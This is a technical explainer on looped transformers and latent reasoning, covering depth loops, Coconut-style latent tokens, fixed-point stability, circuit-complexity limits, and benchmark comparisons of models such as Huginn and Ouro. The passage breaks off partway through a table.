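# Repeated hidden-state updates in latent reasoning: whether they work and how to keep them stable

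## What it means to update a hidden state repeatedly

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors instead of in written text. One way to do this is to apply the same part of the network to those vectors several times before the model produces a word. Each repetition adds computation without adding weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), so a small model can run as long a calculation as a much larger one. But repeatedly feeding a computation's output back in as input can cause problems that ordinary networks mostly avoid. The vectors can grow without limit, cycle endlessly, or settle into a state that gives a wrong answer.

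### One pass through an ordinary model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention brings information from earlier text positions into the vector at the current one, and a feedforward network then processes each position's vector separately. Each part computes a correction and adds it to the existing vector, which *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) writes as "identity plus something". Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. A model's hidden state is the vectors it holds at each position between layers.

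After the last layer, the output head multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and $\text{softmax}(Wh)$ converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A forward pass is one run of this computation from embeddings to probabilities.

A transformer with $L$ layers applies exactly $L$ layers to each token, a limit that *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) describes as a hard-coded, uniform compute budget. In *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, Ge and Liao (2026) point out that "what's 2+2" and a 30×30 maze pass through the same number of layers. Written chain of thought gets around this limit. The model writes an intermediate step and later passes take it as input, so the whole calculation can use far more than $L$ layer applications.

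A token carries much less information than a hidden state can hold, though. A final hidden state might represent several plausible next steps at once, but decoding selects only one token. Later positions can still attend to what the earlier layers computed, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026) slightly overstates the loss when it describes everything beyond the chosen token as discarded. But in an ordinary transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, at 40,960 bits. The larger figure is the hidden state's maximum capacity, so it gives little indication of how much information a model actually stores there.

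### Looping layers at one position

A looped model sends the hidden state through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. Most recent designs divide the layers by role. The prelude runs once and encodes the input as $e$. The recurrent block runs $T$ times, and each time it takes the current hidden state together with $e$ and returns a new hidden state. The coda runs once, at the end, and produces the probabilities for the next token:

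$$e = \text{prelude}(\text{input}), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, e), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{coda}(h_T)$$

Drawn in words:

> text → prelude → *e* → [ *h* and *e* → recurrent block → new *h* ], *T* times → coda → next token

One application of $f$ is an update. Papers also call it an iteration, a loop or a recurrence.

The standard example is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues present in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has two prelude layers, four recurrent layers and two coda layers, which unfold to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers at 32 updates. The hidden state starts as random noise, and the end state is meant to be the same whatever the noise was. Supplying $e$ again at every update is called input injection. Huginn cannot work without it because the starting state is noise, so the question can enter the loop only through $e$. It matters in other designs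 too. Ge and Liao describe a small recursive model for Sudoku whose performance fell substantially when its builders removed the link from each update back to the starting state.

Some looped models have no separate prelude or coda. Ouro, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), loops all its layers between the embedding and the output head. With one update, it is an ordinary transformer. Its defining equation also has no input injection. The embedded text enters once, at the start, and later updates work from what remains of it in the hidden state.

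### Feeding the final vector back as input

The other form of iteration leaves the layer stack alone and changes what comes in at the next position. The final hidden state is a vector of the same width as a token's embedding, so it can take an embedding's place. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, do exactly this in a method they call Coconut:

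> question → whole model → final *h* → (in place of the next word's embedding) → whole model → new final *h* → … → answer in words

If a special marker at position $i$ opens the latent stretch, the model's inputs by position $t$ are

$$e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), \; h_i, \; h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}$$

where $e(x)$ here means the embedding of token $x$. A second marker closes the stretch, and ordinary text resumes. Each vector that goes back in this way is a latent token; Hao and colleagues say "continuous thought".

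In a depth loop with input injection, $f$ and $e$ stay the same across updates, and only the hidden state changes. Each latent token, however, takes up a new position in the sequence, and every later pass can attend to it, so the rule that produces the next vector changes slightly at every step. Mathematical results about repeating one fixed rule therefore apply directly to depth loops but only approximately to latent tokens.

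The term "hidden state" can be confusing here, because the survey by Zhu, Peng and colleagues reserves it for a model's stored memory of past positions and calls the vectors between layers "activations".

### Memory, compute and what a reader can see

A depth loop saves weights but not computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion would. Repeated updates do not lengthen the text, and the hidden state takes no extra memory because each update overwrites the last one. The attention cache can grow, however. It stores a key vector and a value vector for every position and layer so that the model need not recompute them for each new token. Each update adds a new set unless the updates share one cache, which Huginn allows.

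Training is more demanding because the usual method works backwards through every step of the calculation, so it must store the intermediate results. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the memory this takes grows in proportion to the number of updates, $K$.

A latent token takes about as much compute and memory as a written token: one pass through the whole model, one more position in the context and one more entry in the cache. Latent reasoning can therefore save compute or memory over written chain of thought only by using fewer tokens. Training is less efficient with latent tokens than with written ones. A model can process a written solution from its training data in a single parallel pass because all the words are already available. With $n$ latent tokens, Hao and colleagues need $n+1$ sequential passes because each vector is the input for the next.

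Written chain of thought gives the reader an incomplete record of what happened inside the model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that safety researchers value these written steps because they have helped developers catch misbehaviour. A depth loop leaves no trace in the text, so the reader can't tell how many updates took place. The model can still write a chain of thought between its loops, as the "Thinking" versions of Ouro do. Latent tokens take the place of written steps. Someone with access to the model's internals can apply the output head to a latent token and see which words it lies closest to, though Hao and colleagues stress that the vector was never meant to translate back into language.

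### What repetition does to a single number

Most of what can go right or wrong in a loop shows up already when the hidden state is one number. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, warms up with the update

$$h_{t+1} = a \, h_t + c$$

which keeps a fraction $a$ of the old value and adds a constant. The fraction that an update keeps directly is the carry. With $c = 2$ and a start at 0, everything depends on $a$. (The values of $a$ outside the range from 0 to 1 are no longer fractions in the ordinary sense, but a real network can behave as if it had them.)

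| $a$ | First values | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 0, 2, 3.8, 5.42, 6.88 | settles at 20, slowly |
| 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | grows by 2 each time, without limit |
| 1.1 | 0, 2, 4.2, 6.62, 9.28 | grows faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 0, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 | settles at 1.33, overshooting on the way |
| −1 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | repeats for ever |
| −1.5 | 0, 2, −1, 3.5, −3.25 | swings ever wider |

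In the top row, 4 is a fixed point: put 4 in and 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 comes out. Solving $h = ah + c$ gives the general formula $h^* = c/(1-a)$, which is why a larger carry leads to a larger resting value. Subtracting $h^*$ from both sides of the update gives

$$h_{t+1} - h^* = a \, (h_t - h^*)$$

so each update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by $a$. The whole table follows from this, apart from the row for $a = 1$, which has no fixed point. When $a$ is 0.5, four updates remove about 94% of the starting distance; when $a$ is 0.9 the same progress takes 27. A fixed point can also exist without attracting anything. For $a = 1.1$ there is one at −20, and a state that starts anywhere else moves away from it.

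Three terms from dynamical systems describe these outcomes. A state settles when successive updates change it less and less as it nears a fixed point. It is in an orbit when it keeps moving but stays within bounds, as in the row for −1. An orbit in a real model may never repeat exactly. A state diverges when it grows without limit. Buehlmaier saw all three in small looped transformers, where a minority of randomly initialised networks had still not settled after 20,000 updates.

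The usual test for whether the state has settled is to run one more update and measure how far the state moves. This distance, called the fixed-point residual, can be small either because the state is near the fixed point or because it is converging slowly. In the one-number case, the residual equals $|1-a|$ times the distance to the fixed point, so a residual of 0.1 means the state is 0.2 away if $a$ is 0.5, but 10 away if $a$ is 0.99.

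### From one number to thousands

In real updates, what the layers add is not constant but depends on the hidden state they receive, so the update is closer to $h_{t+1} = a h_t + g(h_t)$. Near a fixed point $h^*$, each update multiplies a small disturbance by $a + g'(h^*)$, where $g'$ is the slope of $g$. The disturbance dies out when this multiplier is between −1 and 1. For example, if the carry $a$ is 0.9 and the slope is −0.5, the multiplier is 0.4 and the state settles faster than it would with the carry alone. If the slope is +0.2, the multiplier is 1.1 and the state moves away from the fixed point even though the carry is below 1.

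Huginn's hidden state has 5,280 numbers at every text position, and a change in one can affect many others, so a single multiplier can't describe how a disturbance changes. The Jacobian can. It is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in number $i$ of the result per small change in number $j$ of the input. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips a disturbance, and the factor for each direction is an eigenvalue. (Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the disturbance rotates as it grows or shrinks.) The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and it plays the same role as the size of $a$ in the table. If it is below 1 at a fixed point, small disturbances eventually die out, and if it is above 1, some of them grow. Two separate numbers with multipliers 0.5 and 0.9 have a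 spectral radius of 0.9, because the slower one determines how quickly the pair settles.

"Eventually" and "small" both matter in that rule. A disturbance can grow for several updates before it shrinks, because a matrix's operator norm, the largest factor by which it can enlarge a vector in one step, may be well above its spectral radius. The rule also covers only the neighbourhood of one fixed point. Guaranteeing that every starting state ends in the same place requires a stronger property. It is sufficient for the update to be contractive, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* states the guarantee in this form. Transformer blocks are not automatically contractive. In Buehlmaier's experiments with a single carry for the whole hidden state, none of the tested blocks was contractive, but the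 fixed points he verified were locally stable.

This mathematics does not guarantee that a settled state gives the right answer. Buehlmaier trained a small looped model on a copying task and found that it answered correctly only within a few updates of its trained depth, the number of updates used in training. When it ran until its state settled, it no longer answered correctly. Researchers disagree about whether settling is desirable. Ge and Liao call it "death for a reasoning system" because further updates to a settled state accomplish nothing, while one family of models uses the fixed point as its output.

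### From Universal Transformers to Astra

Repeated layers predate the current interest in reasoning models. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the transformer's stack of distinct layers with one block that repeatedly updates every position's vector, and added a halting rule that let each position stop after a different number of updates. On a set of questions about short stories, the average number of updates per position rose with the number of facts the answer depended on, from 2.3 for one fact to 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three, though the spread within each group was wide.

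A year later, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed in *Deep Equilibrium Models* that each further application of a shared layer tends to contribute less, until the state reaches a fixed point. Their model therefore solves for this point, $z^* = f(z^*; x)$, directly with a root-finding algorithm, which in practice is faster than repeating $f$. Training needs information only from the solution, not from the steps leading to it, so memory use stays constant however deep the equivalent network would be. In their experiments, training memory fell by up to 88%.

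In December 2024, Coconut added latent tokens to GPT-2, a small pretrained language model. In February 2025, Huginn scaled the depth loop to 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens. Ouro, in October 2025, used smaller models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters but trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens. The published versions of Ouro use four updates.

In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model loops layers. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki did not deny it, and said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), published after the model's release, still referred to "architecture rumors". Pachocki's figure implies a limit on how many steps Astra can compute in sequence before it has to output a token, but doesn't show how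 many of those steps come from repeated layers.

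## Deciding whether a problem needs repeated updates

Repeated updates are worth building only for problems that need more sequential steps than one pass through the layers provides. The number of sequential steps a problem needs is its serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. A large problem can have little serial depth. For example, counting the ones in a string of a million bits takes many operations, but most of them can run in parallel.

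### Following eight pointers

Suppose a text lists pairs of numbers in shuffled order, and the pair "3, 7" means that 3 points to 7. The question is where a reader ends up after starting at 3 and following eight pointers. The full chain is

> 3 → 7 → 1 → 9 → 4 → 12 → 6 → 10 → 2

An attention layer can look up one pointer by finding the pair that begins with the current number and copying the pair's second number. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, so the whole chain takes eight layers.

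Doubling is faster. Every number looks up its destination at the same time, and in each round it jumps to its current destination and copies that number's jump:

| Round | Length of jump | Destination from 3 | How 3 finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | the text gives it |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 jumps to 7, and 7 jumps to 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 jumps to 1, and 1 jumps to 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 jumps to 4, and 4 jumps to 2 |

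Doubling follows eight pointers in three rounds, while the simple walk needs eight rounds. But doubling makes more lookups in total. If the text contains 16 numbers, it makes 48 lookups and the walk makes eight. With a fixed number $L$ of rounds, the walk can follow at most $L$ pointers and doubling at most $2^L$.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

Complexity theory suggests that even a cleverer method could not follow chains of any length with a fixed number of layers. It models parallel computation as circuits, which are networks of simple gates, and a circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer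 with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, even if its width or the number of blank "padding" positions it can compute in grows polynomially with the input length $n$. The proof assumes that each number in the model has about $\log n$ bits and that an algorithm with very little memory can generate the weights.

Two useful problems probably lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. One is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. Following pointers is the special case where each node has a single outgoing link. The other is recognising the harder regular languages, which means tracking which of a fixed number of states a system is in while reading one symbol at a time. In Merrill and Sabharwal's test case, the model has to work out how five objects are arranged after a long sequence of shuffles.

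Both problems become solvable if depth grows with the logarithm of the input length:

- For any regular language, there is a looped transformer with 8 layers in its recurrent block and 9 after it that recognises strings of length $n$ in $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ updates. The same weights work at every length.
- For connectivity in a graph of $n$ nodes, 17 layers before the loop, 2 inside it and 1 after it are enough, again with $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ updates.

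The connectivity construction is doubling again. If $B_\ell(i,j)$ means that a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps leads from $i$ to $j$, then each update computes

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{for some } k,\; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

The model needs a padding position for every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$, so a graph with 128 nodes needs about 2.1 million. The model also needs some attention heads that can look ahead in the text, which most language models lack. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, and nobody would build a model this way.

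The limits on fixed depth apply to inputs of unlimited length. If the builder knows the maximum length, an ordinary stack of layers may be deep enough. Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity construction takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes. For regular languages, a version with separate layers takes $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$, so 32 layers can handle strings of 64 symbols. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107, which leaves out the rounding up.)

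Their training experiments closely matched the theory. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million shuffle sequences of up to 1,024 symbols and recorded the longest sequence that the best model of each size could track. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about seven symbols. None of these models was looped, so the result supports depth in general rather than looping specifically.

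Logarithmic depth also has limits. For example, computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit can require evaluating its gates one after another. A model whose depth grows only logarithmically cannot compute the output for circuits of every size unless every problem with an efficient algorithm also has a very fast parallel one, which most theorists doubt.

### The conjecture behind these limits

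The claim that fixed-depth transformers can't track the five objects rests on an unproved conjecture, $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with gates of at most two inputs, and the five-object task is among the hardest of them. Graph connectivity and long pointer chains are at least as hard, so fixed-depth transformers can't solve them either if the conjecture holds. If the conjecture were false, constant-depth circuits could solve the five-object task and this argument against fixed-depth transformers would fail, but the looped constructions would still work.

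Whether $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$ still seems to be an open question, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the second half of 2026. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) listed strong lower bounds against $\mathsf{TC}^0$ as a central open problem. None of the theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results as of 7 October, settles the question. That includes its proof that random choices add no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory ($\mathsf{L} = \mathsf{RL} = \mathsf{BPL}$). The November breakthroughs that Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* concern algebraic computation and matrix multiplication, and don't settle it either.

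Still, a standard conjecture can turn out to be false. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that in October, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many hardness results had assumed.

### Why not write the steps down?

Written chain of thought also adds serial depth, so a model can follow eight pointers without a loop by writing eight numbers.

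In principle, repeated updates can replace a given number of written steps. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove this for a transformer that takes inputs of a fixed length $n$, writes $m$ steps and always picks the highest-scoring token. A looped transformer with a constant number of extra layers produces the same output after $m$ updates. It needs $m$ blank positions after the input, a few more attention heads, and extra width that grows with $\log(n+m)$. Each update fills in one blank position, so the loop takes as many steps as the written version. A counter keeps the other positions unchanged, attention passes each result to the next position, and the feedforward layers imitate choosing a token and embedding it. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

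Loops save steps when many of a problem's operations can be done in parallel. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* represents a calculation as a graph whose nodes are operations. Written reasoning evaluates the nodes one by one, so the number of steps grows with the size of the graph. A loop can evaluate all the nodes at the same depth in one update, so the number of updates grows only with the length of the longest path. Doubling with 16 numbers would take 48 written steps but three loop updates. However, the model must be large enough to do all the operations in an update at once, and the paper's theorem allows a different model for each input length.

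A very short chain of thought adds no power at all in this theory. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) includes a simple proof. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and $c \log_2 n$ written steps, the number of possible texts is

$$V^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 V}$$

which is polynomial in $n$. A constant-depth circuit can include a separate checker for each possible text, run all the checkers at once, and accept if any of them finds a valid text that ends in "yes". So a logarithmic number of written steps stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, whereas the same number of updates gets beyond it if the conjecture holds.

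The proof can't extend to longer chains, because $T$ written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with about $T$ gates. A model that can write at length can therefore solve the same problems as a loop, but in more steps. Unlike a deterministic loop, it can also choose its tokens at random. *A Formal Comparison* proves that this lets chain of thought estimate the number of solutions to some problems where a deterministic loop could not compute the count.

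### One shared rule or many separate layers

Serial depth is a reason to have more layers, but those layers don't have to share weights. The argument for sharing them is that if every step of a problem applies the same rule, separate layers have to learn the rule again in each layer that might use it, while a loop trains the same weights at every step.

On simple tasks, looping one layer works almost as well as stacking the same number of separate layers, so nearly all the improvement over a single layer comes from depth. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers. A single layer got 0.0% of the sums right, the same layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and 12 separate layers got 100%. When models had to follow 32 hops through a string of letters, one layer got 49.0%, that layer looped six times got 99.5%, and six separate layers got 99.6%.

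Pointer-following gives the loop a clearer advantage. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) linked 16 numbers in a cycle and asked models to follow up to 15 pointers. No question needs more than eight steps, because the longer paths can be followed backwards in fewer. The paper compared a four-layer block looped eight times with a stack of 32 separate layers, which has eight times as many weights. At the learning rate used for most of the experiments, the looped model solved the task in all five training runs and the stack in none. At a lower rate, the stack succeeded in four of five runs, and at a still lower rate each model succeeded only once. So the stack can learn the task, but it is more sensitive to how it is trained. Some of that difference may come from the looped model's different initialisation and its learned signal for which update it is on.

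The models in this experiment did not learn doubling. In most of the runs that Sesodia and colleagues examined with at least as many updates as pointers, the model followed about one pointer per update. A model with only four updates, each of eight layers, followed several pointers per update. No model with eight or fewer layer applications in total solved the task. A builder who uses the logarithmic theorems to choose the number of updates will probably choose too few.

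### Sudoku and mazes

The largest gaps between looped and ordinary models are on puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, are small networks that learn one kind of puzzle at a time. Each keeps two hidden states and updates one more often than the other. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) compares them with ordinary stacks on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard 9×9 Sudokus, and Maze-Unique, a set of mazes with only one correct path each. An answer counts only if all of it is right.

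| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| 4 separate layers | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 separate layers | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 64 separate layers | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 55.0% | 0.3% |
| TRM | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 99.8% | 93.0% |

HRM's Sudoku score comes from earlier work. Huang and colleagues trained the Equilibrium Reasoner so that its updates settle on correct answers. It also restarts from several random states and combines the results.

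The table doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing, which is only one of five changes Huang and colleagues list between an ordinary stack and their iterative model. Another is correcting the model at several points during its run instead of only at the end. The iterative model is also much deeper. Each iteration is equivalent to 42 layers, so the up to 16 iterations used in training come to as many as 672. The researchers tried a 256-layer ordinary stack, but it ran out of memory. Even so, going from 4 to 64 layers improved the ordinary stack by less than one percentage point on Sudoku, which suggests that a deeper one wouldn't have come close to the iterative model.

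It is also unclear which part of HRM produces its gains. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, replaced HRM's two-speed network with an ordinary transformer of similar size and found that performance changed little. The outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its own answer, mattered much more. But this loop also gives the model more corrections during training, so some of its benefit may come from those corrections rather than from the additional computation.

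Another objection is that a network that solves Sudokus can't do anything else, and Sesodia and colleagues' largest model has only about 26 million weights. Narrow tasks let researchers check each intermediate step, which natural text rarely allows. But researchers can't infer from these tasks how much a general language model would gain, although Saunshi and colleagues did find that looping helped language models more with reasoning than with recalling facts.

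### Combining known facts

Some questions require both recall and reasoning, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" A model may have learned that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, yet fail to combine the two facts in a single pass. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) attributes this failure to where the facts are stored. An ordinary transformer identifies the performer in its early layers and needs the fact about his spouse in later ones. If training has stored that fact only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it. A looped model runs through the same layers again on the next update, so it can retrieve the fact then.

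One test used 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models saw every fact in training, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step training question. The models were then tested on two-step questions made only from that 5%. An ordinary four-layer model failed completely, and so did an eight-layer one. The same four layers applied twice learned to answer after about 7,000 passes through the training data. Applied four times, they needed about 2,000. The eight-layer model found the intermediate entity, but only around its seventh layer, too late to look up the second fact.

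### Chains longer than those in training

Kohli and colleagues also tested chains of many facts. They started with short chains and added longer ones each time the model reached 95% accuracy. Every model struggled on chains longer than it had seen in training when it ran the same number of updates as in training. Running more updates at test time helped if the model had trained with more than four. With these extra updates, a model trained with eight updates on chains of up to 16 facts could solve chains of 24. Ordinary stacks of 8, 16 and 24 layers could not solve chains longer than those they had trained on.

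Training with more updates let the models reach longer chains. Among models trained on chains of up to 12 facts, those trained with six updates reached chains of 14 facts, and those trained with eight reached 19.

Too many updates made the answers worse, an effect known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the correct entity and the highest-scoring incorrect one. In the models they analysed, the gap grew with each update up to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline could make their answers wrong. Varying the number of updates between two and eight during training greatly slowed the decline. Input injection, which earlier researchers had used against overthinking, did not solve the problem here.

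An earlier version of the experiment produced a far more impressive but misleading result. Models trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to solve chains of 80. When Kohli and colleagues replaced individual hidden states with ones from other questions, only replacements near the end of the chain affected the answer much, because the last few relations in that dataset almost determined it. They then rebuilt the data so that no two entities lead to the same place through the same relation, which makes the answer depend on every step. Anyone who reports success on very long chains should rule out this kind of shortcut.

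### Features that favour iteration

A task is a good candidate for repeated updates if it has most of these features:

- **The chain of dependent steps grows with the input.** If the longest chain is short and known in advance, an ordinary stack is simpler to train.
- **Each step applies the same rule.** Following links and checking Sudoku constraints are examples. A task whose steps all differ gives a shared block less to reuse.
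- **Many intermediate results change together**, such as the cells of a grid or the nodes of a graph. For a single chain, writing out the steps is cheap and leaves a record that people can read.
- **Some inputs are much harder than others.** Huang and colleagues' model settled on easy puzzles within five iterations and needed far more for the hardest.
- **The task has a definite answer.** Random sampling and approximate counting favour written steps.

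Before building a loop, it is worth training a few ordinary models with different numbers of layers and noting the longest chain each can solve. If that length increases with the number of layers, as it did for Merrill and Sabharwal, serial depth is limiting the model. If it stays the same, iteration may still help. On Sudoku-Extreme, adding separate layers made almost no difference, but TRM solved most of the puzzles.

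## Estimating what extra updates gain in a language model

Suppose a looped language model has 24 layers and runs them four times for each token. It can be compared with three ordinary models. The first has 24 layers and is trained on the same data, so it has the same number of weights but uses a quarter of the compute per token. The second has 96 layers, so it uses the same compute per token but has about four times as many weights. The third has 24 layers but is trained on about four times as much text, so that both training runs use the same compute. Looped models usually beat the first and lose to the second. Against the third, the result depends on how much compute both training runs use. Claims about looped models often don't make clear which comparison they rest on.

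Many of the results below are losses or perplexities. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower is better for both.

### Four models trained with a loop

Huginn and Ouro are the largest of the four projects considered here, but the two later projects ran more controlled comparisons. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights that repeat only their middle third, with a carry held below 1 to keep the hidden state bounded. In *ARLoop*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2026) had each layer use attention to weight the results from each recent group of layers, instead of reading the residual stream's plain sum.

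| Model | Weights | Distinct layers | Updates in training | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 | random (32 is the usual number in tests) | 800 billion |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 8, later 4 | 7.7 trillion |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 7.7 trillion |
| Parcae (largest) | 1.3 billion | 24 | random, 8 on average | 104 billion |
| ARLoop (largest) | 1.2 billion | 24 | 3 | 500 billion |

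Zhu and colleagues made the larger Ouro by copying the smaller one and duplicating its layers after 3 trillion tokens of shared training. Until then, the model had used eight updates. They cut the number to four because the loss kept spiking, not because more updates had stopped helping. Other looped language models from 2026 include Loopies and Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Yao and colleagues list among related work.

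### Accuracy at each number of updates

The simplest test is to vary the number of updates in one trained model. Geiping and colleagues did this with Huginn on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). The scores are percentages, and random guessing would give about 25.

| Updates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
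|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Going from 16 updates to 32 nearly doubles the computation and adds half a point or less.

Ouro's scores rise faster and then fall, and so do those of its "Thinking" versions, which also write a chain of thought. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level science and maths problems, and AIME is an American maths competition.

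| Updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
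| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 39.0 |

Every row peaks between three and five updates, close to the trained depth of four. The extra updates lower MMLU scores by only two or three points, but they cut the larger Thinking model's OlympiadBench score by almost half. That model writes long solutions, so small errors at each token may add up. The smaller Ouro ran eight updates during its first 3 trillion training tokens and still did worse at eight than at four, so the peak seems to follow the depth used later in training. However, both base models kept giving fewer harmful answers to a set of 330 dangerous requests as the number of updates rose to eight.

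The first column of these tables is a poor baseline. A looped model stopped after one update is much worse than an ordinary model of the same size, because it wasn't trained to stop there. At 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 29.2 on HellaSwag with one update and 48.8 with 32, an apparent gain of 19.6 points. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, scored 37.3, so the real gain was 11.5 points. Ouro has the same problem. Its training loss weights each update by a learned exit gate. In one of Zhu and colleagues' smaller experiments, the gate gave the first update 0.04% of the weight and the fourth 53%.

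This also weakens the evidence about which subjects benefit. Between one update and four, the smaller Ouro's score rose from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% on formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% on global facts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that updates help a model use knowledge more than store it. But the score on high school psychology also doubled, from 42% to 84%, while abstract algebra rose only from 27% to 36%. Their experiment with small models that memorised invented biographies is better evidence. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per weight, so repeating the layers did not increase how much they could store.

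### Equal weights and equal data

Huginn can be compared cleanly with its ordinary twin only at 180 billion training tokens. With 32 updates, Huginn beat the twin by 7.2 points on ARC-Easy and answered 9.0% of GSM8K's school maths problems correctly, against the twin's 1.8%. Geiping and colleagues describe the advantage as larger on hard tests such as ARC-Challenge than on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling facts. The maths scores fit that description, but Huginn's lead was smaller on ARC-Challenge (2.2 points) than on SciQ (7.4 points).

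Prairie and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison at four model sizes. They tuned the learning rates for the ordinary transformers and reused them for Parcae, which, if anything, favoured the transformers. Core is the average score on 22 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning.

| Weights | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Parcae | Core, transformer | Core, Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
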